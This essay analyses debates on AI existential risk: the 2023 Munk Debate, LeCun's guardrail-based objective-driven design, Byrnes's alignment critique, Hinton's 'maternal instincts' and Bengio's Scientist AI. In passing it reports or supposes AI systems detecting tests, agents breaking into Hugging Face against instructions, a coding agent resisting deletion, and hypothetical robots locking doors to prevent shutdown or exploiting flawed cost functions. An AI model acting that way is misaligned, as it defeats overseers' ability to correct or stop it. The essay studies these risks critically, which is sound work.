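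According to Video Highlight's summary of the recording, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark opened by arguing that the damage a technology can do grows with its power, from thrown rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons. He said LeCun's method of building something, finding the faults and refining it works for weaker technologies but not for superhuman intelligence. This was his best point against LeCun's favourite comparison, the turbojet, because engineers survived jet engine failures and could learn from them.

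He then named three ways humanity could lose everything to AI. An AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing forests for money. A murderous person might give orders to an obedient AI. Or machines might outcompete us, as firms with AI managers and armies with AI generals beat those without them, until people no longer control anything that matters.

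LeCun answered that no superhuman machine will appear overnight. He said engineers would first build a machine about as clever as a mouse, check that it behaves well, and only then build a cleverer one. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a sudden leap, but it is weaker against Tegmark's point about failure, because it works only if good behaviour at one level predicts good behaviour at the next. It may not, since current models can often detect that they are being tested, which a mouse-level machine could not do.

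LeCun also promised that AI would be subservient, with objectives and something like empathy hard-wired into it, and he wanted it to be open, like Wikipedia. *Munk Debate on AI*, a short commentary sympathetic to LeCun, quotes Bengio's reply that proposing solutions means "there is a problem that needs to be fixed". LeCun could accept that and still oppose the motion, since he expected to fix the problem. But he could no longer treat the danger as pure science fiction, as he had when he described to Griffiths a machine that becomes superintelligent the day someone turns it on.

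### Mitchell's separate case

Mitchell disagreed with LeCun about the prospect of superhuman AI. She did not think anyone was close to building it, and she told Griffiths that existing systems had no desires or agency of their own. She noted that people had made similar predictions about superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s and had been wrong.

Tegmark made the good point that researchers had also underestimated progress. He told Griffiths that only three years earlier, most of them had thought a machine that mastered language was decades away. A record of bad forecasts is a reason for wide uncertainty, which did not help Mitchell because she needed the audience to be confident that the danger was remote. Bengio made a related point on stage. He said that nobody has evidence of a teapot orbiting among the planets, an old philosophical example, but everyone can see that AI systems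 have been getting more intelligent.

Mitchell's strongest evidence was her correction of a *New York Times* report. The paper had said that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-job website, to solve one of the puzzles that keep bots off web pages, and lied to the worker about being visually impaired. Mitchell found that a human had suggested TaskRabbit and done all the typing, because GPT-4 had no access to the web. Her correction was a useful warning against reading intentions into a system that people are steering. That warning doesn't apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 against their written instructions, and they make her description of AI as a tool without agency much harder to defend than it was in 2023.

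Mitchell also attacked what she called the fallacy of dumb superintelligence, the idea that a superintelligent machine told to fix climate change might get rid of the people causing it. She said that a machine so lacking in common sense would not be smarter than us. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* describes an earlier podcast in which she had already argued to Russell that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by incomplete instructions.

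The usual reply is that someone can understand what people want without wanting it too, as a con man does with his victims. One reader of von Wendt's piece complained that Bengio and Tegmark missed the chance to say this. Tegmark came close when he called it naive to expect a smarter AI to care about people and added that human intelligence hadn't helped the mammoths. Mitchell's argument refutes stories in which a brilliant machine misunderstands a simple request, but it doesn't address Russell's coffee robot, which could know that people dislike being disabled and still gain nothing by sparing them.

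### What got no answer on stage

LeCun's docile AI would deal with Tegmark's first threat, if engineers could build it. It would not deal with the third, because a machine can outcompete people while obeying every order. A firm's owners would choose an AI manager because it made them more money, and their rivals would then have to do the same. Mitchell doubted that AI would reliably make firms more competitive, and the opponents of the motion argued that people had kept their abilities after writing and calculators arrived. Tegmark replied that when machines overtook human muscle, people could still work with their brains, but that superhuman AI would leave them no such alternative. LeCun and Mitchell replied only that such AI would not come soon and would always be helpful.

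LeCun gave a poor answer to the threat from malicious people. He said that good people are far more numerous and better funded, so they will have the more powerful AI, and he pointed to social media companies that already use AI to take down hate speech and terrorist propaganda. Catching 95% of such posts is a success, but a defence that stops 95% of attempts to start an extinction-level pandemic would still let through about one in twenty, and one would be a catastrophe. When the others pointed out that attackers sometimes have the advantage, the reply was that there is no reason to think they always will. But attackers only need the advantage once to pose an existential threat, if they have it in a field where the damage spreads.

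Mitchell's answer on misuse was better. She said that instructions for making weapons are already online, and that an attacker still has to get through many layers of protective institutions and technology. Tegmark's pre-debate claim that AI could do a year's research in nine hours bears only on her first point. Faster research could lead to a weapon design that isn't online, but somebody would still have to make the weapon and spread it. Nobody on stage had the facts to settle how much protection those later steps give.

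Bengio and Tegmark also left a gap, because Mitchell wanted evidence and they never described step by step how an AI would kill everyone. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, the podcasters Tim Scarfe and David Foster object that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism for extinction. A supporter of the motion can reply that a person can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing the champion's moves in advance. That is reasonable if the more capable opponent already exists and is playing to win. Mitchell and LeCun disagreed with Bengio and Tegmark about whether AI will become such an opponent, and the chess comparison doesn't help settle that.

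### The missing probabilities

Tegmark pressed his opponents on how likely it was that machines would replace people at most tasks within 20 years, and what the plan was for each of his three threats. Mitchell declined to give a probability. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million.

The demand was useful because it showed that the two sides disagreed about the size of the risk, not the words of the motion. According to *Munk Debate on AI*, Tegmark said he was only arguing that the risk "is not zero percent", and LeCun said it was negligible. They can both be right, because a risk of one in 100 million isn't zero, but with eight billion people alive it amounts to an average loss of 80 lives. At Tegmark's 10%, the average loss is 800 million. On Tegmark's reading of the motion, people who accept either estimate would vote for it, even though those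 who accept LeCun's should ignore the problem and those who accept Tegmark's should drop almost everything else to work on it.

Neither LeCun nor Tegmark, with his 10%, derived his figure from anything. LeCun's comparison to an asteroid strike makes his figure seem better supported than it is. Astronomers can estimate the asteroid risk from craters and orbits, but no such record exists for superhuman AI.

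Bengio's supposed estimate shows how easily such numbers are misreported. Von Wendt at first reported that Bengio put the probability of existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in the comments that the figure was for superhuman AI. He got it by asking for a show of hands at a workshop of reinforcement learning researchers, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

The probability of catastrophe from superhuman AI is the probability that such AI is built multiplied by the chance that it then ends in disaster. If that chance is one in ten, the workshop's 10% to 50% for superhuman AI becomes 1% to 5% for catastrophe. If it is one in 1,000, the top of the range becomes 0.05%. LeCun could therefore accept the workshop's whole range and still disagree with Bengio about what would follow.

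### Arguing about different questions

The speakers spent much of the evening on whether current systems would soon become superhuman, although the motion did not mention LLMs or set a date. LeCun thought that LLMs were a dead end but that other methods, including his own, could lead to human-level AI. If he was right, any threat would come from a different kind of system, perhaps at a different time, and the motion could still be true.

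LeCun and Bengio also differed over whether to count safety work that nobody had yet done. LeCun saw no existential threat because he expected engineers to deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge a threat so that engineers would deal with it. Measles is a small danger in a country that vaccinates nearly every child, but health officials there still have to treat it as a serious one. It would be a mistake to call the danger small and the vaccination programme unnecessary. LeCun did not quite make that mistake about AI, since he told Griffiths that making AI safe would be a difficult, arduous engineering project. But an audience could easily take his confidence in the result as a reason to relax about the work.

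According to Video Highlight, Tegmark compared those on stage to people in a boat on a river. In his analogy, Bengio thought there might be a waterfall ahead, Mitchell doubted that it existed, and LeCun expected to work out what to do when they got closer. The analogy is unfair to LeCun, who already had a design in mind, but it shows why he and Mitchell needed different replies. Of their two positions, evidence that superhuman AI is coming would count only against Mitchell's, and evidence that engineers cannot control it only against LeCun's.

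Mitchell's main practical argument was that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms AI already does, such as disinformation and bias. This cannot help decide the motion, because the argument works only for someone who already accepts her view of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is one in 100 million, the talk is a distraction, but if it is 10%, the talk is overdue. She made a stronger argument when she warned that exaggerated fears might lead governments to restrict useful AI, which would be a real loss. But the size of that loss is a separate question from the size of the risk. Whether to pause AI development, as Tegmark had called for that year, was also a separate question, since someone can think the risk is serious and the pause a bad idea.

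### Who won the vote?

Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands. He could not see a clear majority and provisionally called it a draw. Ticket-holders were to get a ballot by email within 24 hours.

The first reported result had support for the motion falling to 61%. A later tally, which a reader copied from the debate's website into the comments on von Wendt's piece, put it at 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the organiser's results page, also gives 64%, a drop of three points that made LeCun and Mitchell the winners.

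Three points is very little. Nobody published the number of voters, but suppose that 500 people voted each time and treat them as two random samples. The standard error of a difference between two percentages, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, is

√(0.67 × 0.33/500 + 0.64 × 0.36/500) ≈ 0.030

or three percentage points. The swing is therefore about one standard error, and chance alone would produce one at least that large, in one direction or the other, about a third of the time. With 2,000 voters each time the standard error would be 1.5 points, and the swing would look more like a real one.

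Even then the email ballot would be a problem. If nobody changed their mind, but 50% of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents returned the ballot, support would appear to fall from 67% to 64%. LeCun and Mitchell could have won the debate just because opponents of the motion were slightly keener to vote again.

The voting figures give the net swing, which was three points, so they cannot support the statement in a notice from Munk Debates (2023) that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. If 20% of the audience had moved against the motion and 17% towards it, the swing would still be three points, although 37% would have changed sides. The vote therefore doesn't show whether the 92% who said they had an open mind actually did. It is even weaker evidence about AI, since the voters had no special knowledge of it and had paid to hear people who did.

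Von Wendt suspects that Mitchell helped LeCun by taking a more extreme position, which made LeCun look reasonable and moderate. This is plausible, but von Wendt has no evidence for it and presents it as speculation.

### October 2023: should anyone be able to download powerful AI?

That October, LeCun called on Facebook for the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers, those who believed in AI's power and reliability, to speak up. VentureBeat reports that his post drew more than 150 comments, many from well-known people in the field. If most people who build AI did agree with LeCun, that would be some evidence against Bengio, since they know things about AI that others don't. But most of them had never studied the question of control, and Bengio's own workshop poll has the same weakness.

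Bengio replied that nobody yet understood how to design AI that is both safe and powerful, and called for prudence and heavy investment in safety and governance. LeCun said that plenty of money was already going into making AI safe and reliable, and that people should design safe systems instead of imagining catastrophes. They may have been counting different kinds of spending. A company that stops its chatbot from giving false or offensive answers is spending on reliability, but Bengio wanted methods that would still work on a machine cleverer than its makers. That same month, Bengio and Hinton joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

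The most concrete disagreement was over open release, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and run. LeCun favoured open release, which Meta practised. Bengio compared openly releasing very powerful systems to handing out dangerous weapons. Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, supported the comparison. Bengio agreed with Eisner that nobody can eliminate the risk, but said restricting access to powerful systems would limit the harm.

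Bengio's comparison of AI to weapons depends on what a buyer could do with the product, whatever its designers intended. LeCun objected that people design weapons to do harm and AI to enhance human intelligence, which is true but doesn't address Bengio's point. Farmers use ammonium nitrate to grow crops, but governments still control who can buy it because it can also be used to make bombs.

A better objection is that openness also helps defenders, who can study a model's faults and build their own protections. It also keeps a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone depends on. Tegmark worried about people losing control to machines, but they can also lose it to other people, and restricting access to the best AI gives more power to whoever has it.

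LeCun's support for open release is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. In 2019 and again in 2023, he argued that engineers notice faulty objectives and correct them. But a company can only correct a model that runs on its own computers, not the copies that strangers have downloaded, and some of those strangers may remove any safeguards. This matters more as models become more dangerous, so LeCun would have to show either that no released model will be dangerous enough or that the good people's AI will contain the damage. In VentureBeat's account of the exchange, neither he nor Bengio pursued the point.

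### The quarrel over motives

At the end of October the argument turned to motives. Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that big technology companies were "lying" about some of AI's risks in order to bring in strict regulation and shut out competitors. In his newsletter he wrote that his greatest fear was that overhyped risks, such as human extinction, would let lobbyists win rules that suppress open-source AI.

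Hinton objected publicly. He had quit Google that May, as VentureBeat notes, which suggests he wasn't serving the company's interests. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, wrote in the *Globe and Mail* that the risks kept him awake at night, thinking of his grandson. Ng's explanation fits neither of them. It may still fit some companies, because they were the subject of Ng's complaint and Hinton's departure isn't evidence about the executives who stayed.

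LeCun was more careful. He said that at least one big company, meaning his employer, Meta, was releasing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk". But he added that he had not accused anyone else of lying, and that he thought some technology leaders were sincerely worried. He attributed their mistake to a false belief that superhuman AI was near and would resemble current LLMs, and to a superiority complex that made them think it was fine for them to build such AI but not for the public to have it.

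Only that last belief concerns the risk itself, and LeCun had already bet against it. Any company that warns of extinction and keeps building can fairly be accused of double standards, but its warning could still be true. Meta also had an interest, since rules against open release would have hurt its strategy. Von Wendt wondered whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or came with his job, but he had no more evidence for this than Ng had about Hinton.

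Mitchell had told Griffiths that it is great marketing to say your AI could destroy humanity. If company leaders would give that warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is no evidence of danger and should be ignored. But ignoring it leaves the other evidence about the danger unchanged, and the arguments about goals, misuse and control still need answers, whoever profits from them.

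## Can submission to humans be hard-wired?

At the Munk Debate, LeCun promised that AI would be subservient to people and that engineers would hard-wire something like empathy into it. He had sketched such a machine a year earlier in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which describes an agent that predicts the results of its possible actions and takes the ones with the lowest predicted cost. He later named this approach objective-driven AI. The paper is his most detailed answer to how AI can be controlled, although he calls it a statement of his vision and most of it is about making machines more capable.

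### How the machine would choose an action

Suppose a kitchen robot is slicing a cucumber. In LeCun's design it would go through seven steps:

1. The perception module uses the robot's cameras and other sensors to estimate the state of the world. There is a knife in the robot's hand, for instance, and perhaps a person by the fridge.
2. The actor, the module that chooses what to do, proposes a sequence of movements.
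3. The world model predicts the states that this sequence would lead to.
4. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, higher for worse states, and adds the numbers up.
5. The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total, repeating the earlier steps as often as necessary.
6. The robot carries out only the first movement or two of the best sequence, then starts again from perception.
7. A memory stores the states and their costs for later training.

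Control engineers have planned in much this way since the 1950s, using a method called model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs in that the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function. Planning again after every movement also makes the robot safer, because if someone walks in while it is slicing, it can account for them in its next plan.

The cost module has two parts. Designers write the intrinsic cost, which contains the agent's basic drives and never changes. The agent learns the other part, the critic, by comparing remembered states with the intrinsic costs that came later. A knife balanced on the edge of the counter hasn't hurt anyone yet, but a trained critic would give it a high cost if such knives had fallen on people's feet before.

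LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a talk at MIT, describes the total as a task cost plus the costs of guardrails, which are fixed terms meant to ensure safety. For a plan with n steps, it can be written as

F = T(sₙ) + Σₜ [G₁(sₜ) + G₂(sₜ) + … ]

Here sₜ is the predicted state after step t, T measures how far the final state is from the goal, and each G is one guardrail. The sum runs over every step, so injuring someone along the way counts against a plan even if the result is good. Long tasks have several levels of planning, and guardrails apply at each level. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the plan at one level is to go to the airport, and the plan at a lower level covers how to get down to the street and find a taxi.

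### How this differs from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes an LLM before release so that good answers become more likely. The model then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nothing in the basic design compares the answer with a goal. An objective-driven system would compare possible plans with its objectives every time it planned. A cunning prompt might give it a bad task, but its guardrail objectives would still apply. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes LeCun as saying at a conference in Paris in February 2025 that he wanted systems that are safe by design rather than by fine-tuning.

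His slides include a calculation meant to show that LLMs can't be made reliable without a major redesign. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is one in 1,000, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct. But the formula treats every error as permanent, and today's models often correct their own errors, so it greatly underestimates their reliability. The advantage of checking plans at run time does not depend on this formula.

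The slides also show how a chatbot could work this way. It would plan the meaning of its answer, subject to guardrails for factuality, toxicity and style, and an LLM would then put the answer into words. LeCun writes that this needs no fine-tuning on human ratings. But the system has to calculate how toxic an answer is, and nobody can write a short formula for that. The obvious solution is to train a network on human ratings. The designers would then still need the ratings, but for training the guardrail instead of the chatbot. LeCun lists learning cost modules among the problems to solve.

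### The kitchen knife

LeCun suggested a simpler guardrail in an August 2025 LinkedIn post reported by The Decoder. It would stop a robot from swinging its arm around when people are nearby, especially if the robot is holding a kitchen knife.

Suppose the robot can move fast, at a task cost of 1, or slowly, at a task cost of 3 because the job takes longer. Moving fast near a person has a guardrail cost of 10.

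| Movement | Person in view | 10% chance of a person | Nobody there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 1 |
| Slow | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When the robot detects the person, it moves slowly, as LeCun intends. If it estimates a 10% chance that somebody is there, it averages over the possibilities and moves fast, and one in ten of those movements will swing a knife near somebody. The robot is working correctly, because its designers set the guardrail cost at 10, which makes it move fast whenever the chance of a person is below 20%. Raising the guardrail cost to 1,000 would lower that threshold to 0.2%.

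A higher penalty does not help when the robot's estimate is wrong. If steam has fogged its camera and it puts the chance of a person at 0.1%, it moves fast even with the guardrail set at 1,000. The guardrail is correct and cannot be changed, but the robot is applying it to a false picture of the kitchen. LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems. A guardrail can therefore be no better than the perception and prediction it relies on, and nobody yet knows how to build those parts of the design well.

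### What if the guardrail is absolute?

LeCun sometimes describes guardrails as limits rather than costs. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* reports his view that an AI system could not breach them. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the intrinsic cost would cover violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints". But when a cost is one term in a sum, the robot will violate the constraint if the rest of the plan is good enough to outweigh it.

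An absolute constraint would rule out the fast movement whenever a person was in view, however urgent the task. This improves on a penalty because the designer no longer has to guess how large a penalty would always be enough.

Uncertainty is harder to handle. If the constraint forbids any chance of hurting someone, the robot may have no permitted plan, since even a slow movement could cut a person it hasn't seen. The designer could instead allow fast movements when the chance that a person is near is below some threshold, such as 1%. But a robot that makes 1,000 fast movements a day, each with a 0.9% chance that a person is near, will make about nine a day near people without breaking its rule.

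LeCun's slides also mention planning for the worst case instead of the average. The robot would then compare 11 with 3 whenever a person might be there, and move slowly. This works well in the kitchen because moving slowly is safe and has little downside. Where every option could end badly, the robot would choose the one whose worst outcome was least bad, however unlikely that outcome was.

Absolute constraints also fit awkwardly into the design. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the search can compute which small change to a plan would lower its cost. An absolute constraint gives no such guidance, because the cost doesn't change until the plan violates it. He allows for other search methods in such cases, so the problem is inconvenient but not fatal.

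The larger difficulty is that a constraint, like a penalty, covers only what it specifies. The robot could satisfy the guardrail by locking the kitchen door and then moving fast, at a total cost of 1.5, but the locked door would also keep out anyone who wanted to switch it off. LeCun needs the robot to accept human control in general, and he has proposed a guardrail for that too.

### How fixed is the intrinsic cost?

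LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Neither learning nor anyone outside the system should be able to change it, but his design leaves two ways around this restriction.

One is the configurator, a module that prepares the others for the task at hand. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum,

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

and the configurator sets the weights u₁, u₂ and so on, so that the agent can concentrate on different things at different times. If it turned the weight on the knife guardrail down from 1 to 0.1, moving fast beside a person would cost 2 instead of 11, and the robot would do it with the person in full view. The guardrail itself would not have changed. Designers could prevent this by fixing the weights on safety terms as well, and LeCun's later description of guardrails as immutable may mean just that.

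The agent can also act from habit. Planning takes so much computation that the agent can do it for only one task at a time, so LeCun has it practise by training a fast policy to imitate the results of its planning. This policy goes straight from perception to action without using the world model or the cost, much as people learn to drive without thinking through each movement. But when a robot acts from habit, no guardrail checks its movements. The policy only imitates plans made with the guardrail in place, and its imitation may be wrong in a situation the robot never practised. The promise that the system can act only by optimising its objectives therefore holds only when it is planning.

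Immutability also seems to conflict with LeCun's position in 2019, when he wanted people to update objectives whenever bad effects appeared. The two positions are compatible if he means that nobody should be able to change the cost function of a machine in use, but its makers can correct the next version. The submission guardrail would then also have to prevent the machine in use from resisting replacement, as the coffee robot would.

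LeCun's view of what to build in has changed more clearly. He once said that nobody would give robots human drives such as hunger, but the 2022 paper suggests terms for "pain", "hunger" and "instinctive fears" in a robot, triggered by conditions such as a low battery, excessive force or dangerous heat. These features are sensible in an expensive machine and would be harmless in a weak one, but they are drives for self-preservation. They would give a robot a reason to protect itself even when it had no task to complete.

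### Mothers and servants

Hinton thought that keeping AI submissive would fail because it would be much smarter than people and would find ways around their control. In August 2025 he proposed instead giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would protect people as a mother protects her baby (Fortune, 2025). According to an opinion piece on illuminem, he chose this model because a mother controlled by her baby was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

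LeCun answered on LinkedIn that Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version" of LeCun's own idea. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes the post, in which LeCun named submission to humans and empathy as the two main guardrails and said AI would also need many simple ones, such as not running people over. He compared the guardrails to animal instincts and agreed with Hinton that evolution had hard-wired parenting.

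The two men agree that people should build the right motives into a machine and not rely on outwitting it later. In 2025 LeCun called for giving machines drives, although he is sometimes taken to believe that a machine without human drives will automatically be harmless.

But Hinton had just rejected the first of LeCun's two guardrails, submission to humans. A mother responds to her baby's cries because she cares about it, not because she submits to it, and she takes scissors away from it even if it objects. If AI were like her, people would be safe and often comfortable, but no longer in charge.

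Submission and empathy can also conflict inside one machine. Suppose an old man falls and tells his care robot to go away and not to call anyone. Disobeying him carries a submission penalty of 4, and leaving him injured carries an empathy penalty of 6, so the robot calls an ambulance. If the designers swap the two numbers, it leaves him on the floor. Most people would prefer the first robot unless they knew that it might also refuse to let him switch it off, because it predicts that he would suffer without it. Zhang and colleagues found a mild form of this in a coding agent, which resisted deletion far more often if its memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes.

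This matters most if the designers have made a mistake. People can switch off and correct a submissive machine with faulty empathy, but a maternal machine with slightly wrong ideas about what is good for people may block the correction to protect them. Hinton's plan therefore needs the maternal instinct to be right from the start. LeCun's plan tolerates errors in empathy, but only if submission works and the people giving the orders deserve obedience.

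LeCun does not accept that greater intelligence makes submission unrealistic. Harrison Dupré, in *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, quotes his remark on Twitter that "most people have no problem leading groups of people who are smarter than themselves". Politicians and generals, he pointed out, often have advisers who are smarter than they are. He is right, and this shows that the most intelligent person in a room need not take over. But the advisers are only a little smarter, depend on their employers for a salary, and can go to prison, and most of them have a conscience. LeCun's machine would have none of these restraints unless somebody wrote them into its cost function. The comparison therefore shows that people who already have such restraints can submit, but not that submission can be hard-wired into a machine.

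### Can anyone write the function?

The main technical objection comes from Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to give brain-like AI good motives. He shares many of LeCun's assumptions about what advanced AI will look like. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost module to make a capable machine kind or obedient.

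Byrnes begins with the drives that LeCun did describe. A robot that dislikes running out of power, and predicts that people might not recharge it, has a reason to flatter them or to get control of the charger. Curiosity causes the same problem if people might stop giving the robot interesting things to do. LeCun could remove hunger and pain from the list, but Byrnes thinks curiosity may be essential to the machine's learning. He writes that treating the machine well would not be enough either, because sociopaths also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and they do not become kind when people are kind to them.

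The remedy has to be some drive that favours people, but the paper describes it in only a few phrases. LeCun suggests that the agent could find praise rewarding, enjoy human company, take pleasure in people's joy and find their pain unpleasant. Byrnes tried to turn these suggestions into something an engineer could build, while admitting that LeCun might have meant something else.

In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy and whether one of them is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the scores, with a negative weight on pain. They then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost module, where it rewards the robot for being around happy, grateful people.

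Byrnes next imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin until they are so delirious that they thank it for every dose. They are joyful, nearby, full of praise and not in pain, so the robot gets the best possible score on all five questions. Byrnes argues that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to think the robot would not do this, though he does not claim that it certainly would. He guesses that some failure of this general kind is fairly likely.

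One cause is that the frozen network learned from ordinary scenes but later has to score whatever the robot does. Byrnes gives the example of a robot that likes films of happy people because the network gives them good scores too. The robot starts making its own films and discovers that certain odd textures score better than any real face. It has no reason to avoid this flaw in its cost function, and it has a reason to stop anyone who wants to stop the film.

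The critic can make the same kind of error, because it has to estimate the cost of plans unlike anything in the robot's experience. Since the robot searches for plans with a low predicted cost, it tends to find the ones the critic has misjudged. This makes ordinary mistakes less tolerable than they would be if the robot met them only by accident.

As a rough illustration, suppose a robot considers 1,000 unusual plans that would each really cost 5, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will typically be about 3.2 too low, so one bad plan will appear to cost about 1.8. The robot will choose it over a familiar plan whose cost the critic correctly estimates as 3. If the robot considered only one unusual plan, it would make that mistake about one time in 40. Better planning, which LeCun regards as the route to both intelligence and safety,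 therefore makes the error more likely unless the critic improves too. The experiments on reward models showed the same pattern. They kept the highest-scoring of many answers, which is a crude version of LeCun's search.

One good objection to Byrnes's reconstruction, raised by a reader, was that the intrinsic cost would receive the machine's own summary of the world rather than raw video, so odd textures might not fool it. Byrnes agreed that this could reduce the problem but thought it would make labelling harder, because people would have to score internal states they could not read. The machine would also keep changing those states as it learned, while the cost that depended on them stayed frozen, so a rule about "pain" might end up applying to something else.

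One reader's possible solution was to train other networks to translate the internal states into plain language, and to let the world model's most abstract ideas change slowly enough for people to keep up. The reader thought several years between changes might be necessary, which few companies would accept. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests further changes to LeCun's architecture. Even these sympathetic readers treated alignment as something that still had to be added to the design.

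The best argument for LeCun is that human brains already contain a mechanism of this kind. Most people dislike hurting others because of something in their biology and upbringing. Byrnes accepts this as a reason to think the problem is solvable, but he adds that the mechanism might depend on growing up in a human body, among humans and at human speed, which engineers could hardly reproduce. He was still publishing on social drives in July 2026.

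LeCun could also build guardrails using LLMs, the method he wants to replace. Fine-tuned LLMs are now fairly good at recognising whether a plan is cruel, deceptive or contrary to instructions, even though nobody has written a formula for these things. An objective-driven system could describe its predicted states to an LLM and use the LLM's verdict as a guardrail cost. This would answer Byrnes's complaint that there is no candidate function. However, the system's search might find plans that the LLM wrongly approves of, and LeCun has called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe".

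### LeCun's replies

LeCun does not appear to have answered Byrnes, but he had argued over the same point with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Twitter in April 2023. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. LeCun argued that a system that optimises its objectives while it is running will satisfy them, so people only have to match those objectives to human values. He thought this was less difficult than Yudkowsky claimed.

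The first half is a fair claim for the design if the predictions are accurate. Byrnes's point about the critic shows what happens when they are not. The second half is the question Byrnes asked a few weeks later. In his answer to Yudkowsky, LeCun estimated how hard that problem was but did not offer a solution. The conversation soon became a quarrel over whether Yudkowsky was frightening people irresponsibly and whether LeCun was risking their lives.

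One reason LeCun gave for his confidence was that a "hard takeoff", in which an AI quickly goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is "utterly impossible". If he is right, engineers can improve guardrails in stages, as he proposed at the Munk Debate that June. His MIT slides in July also relied on trial and error in sandboxes. But a score for human happiness that works very well in a robot that can only cook and clean could fail in one that can obtain heroin, because giving people the drug might raise the score.

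In the slides, LeCun also returns to his 2019 comparison of objectives with laws. But laws are written for people who already know what "harm" and "consent" mean, and judges settle unclear cases afterwards. A guardrail cost has to assign a number to every predicted state before the machine acts. Asimov's First Law, which LeCun and Zador mentioned in 2019, would be easy to pass as a law but is very hard to compute as a cost.

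LeCun's later statements mainly express confidence in engineering. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports him as saying that objective-driven systems will be safe by construction, with a level of risk similar to that of air travel. In October 2026 he told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Some of them may, but that doesn't affect whether Byrnes's robot would be kind. LeCun came closest to an answer in the 2025 LinkedIn post, which names the two guardrails that matter most but doesn't explain how to compute either.

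### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun now has the means to test whether submission to humans can be hard-wired. He left Meta in late 2025, and his startup, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). On its website, the company lists "controllable and safe" among the four qualities it wants in its systems, and describes agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails".

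AMI Labs does not appear to have published any safety results by December 2026. There is no public guardrail for submission or empathy, and no test showing that even a simple guardrail survives a determined search for ways around it. Results may still come, since the company is about a year old. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, said in September that it was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing products. Begeek's *World models* (2026) adds that even some partners and suppliers of such companies do not know exactly what the companies are working on, and suggests that the firms are trying not to help competitors. Commercial secrecy is normal, but AMI Labs also promises open publication. A guardrail would be a good thing to publish first, because rivals would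 gain little from it and critics could try to break it.

The published research is about the world models. LeCun's preferred kind, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what will happen and ignores details such as the movement of every leaf. Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 gave theoretical support to this approach but showed that current models are brittle. The brittleness matters more for safety, because a guardrail cannot prevent an accident that the world model fails to predict.

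AMI Labs intends to work in industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare, among other fields. Factories suit its design because simple guardrails work best for machines with few options. Success there would be good evidence for guardrails like the one about the kitchen knife, but weak evidence about submission, because a robot arm can't stop its operators from switching it off. Healthcare would be a better test of submission, because patients give orders that are bad for them, and a system that advises their doctors could learn that some descriptions of a case win approval more easily than others.

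## Would an AI with no goals of its own be safer?

LeCun wants to make AI safe by choosing its goals carefully, whereas Bengio would start with a system that has no goals in the world. He calls it Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who wants to understand events without steering them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan without equations. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, has since been working on the mathematics.

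### What the system would learn

A Scientist AI would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given the AI's training data. The ideal estimate is the Bayesian posterior probability, which you find by starting with a probability and adjusting it according to how well each possible explanation fits the evidence.

Suppose one in ten drugs of a certain kind works, and a company says that its drug works. If companies say this about 95% of the drugs that work and 90% of those that don't, the claim is almost no evidence, and it raises the probability that the drug works only from 10% to 10.5%. If a clinical trial comes out positive for 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't, a positive result is much better evidence, and it raises the probability from 10% to 64%.

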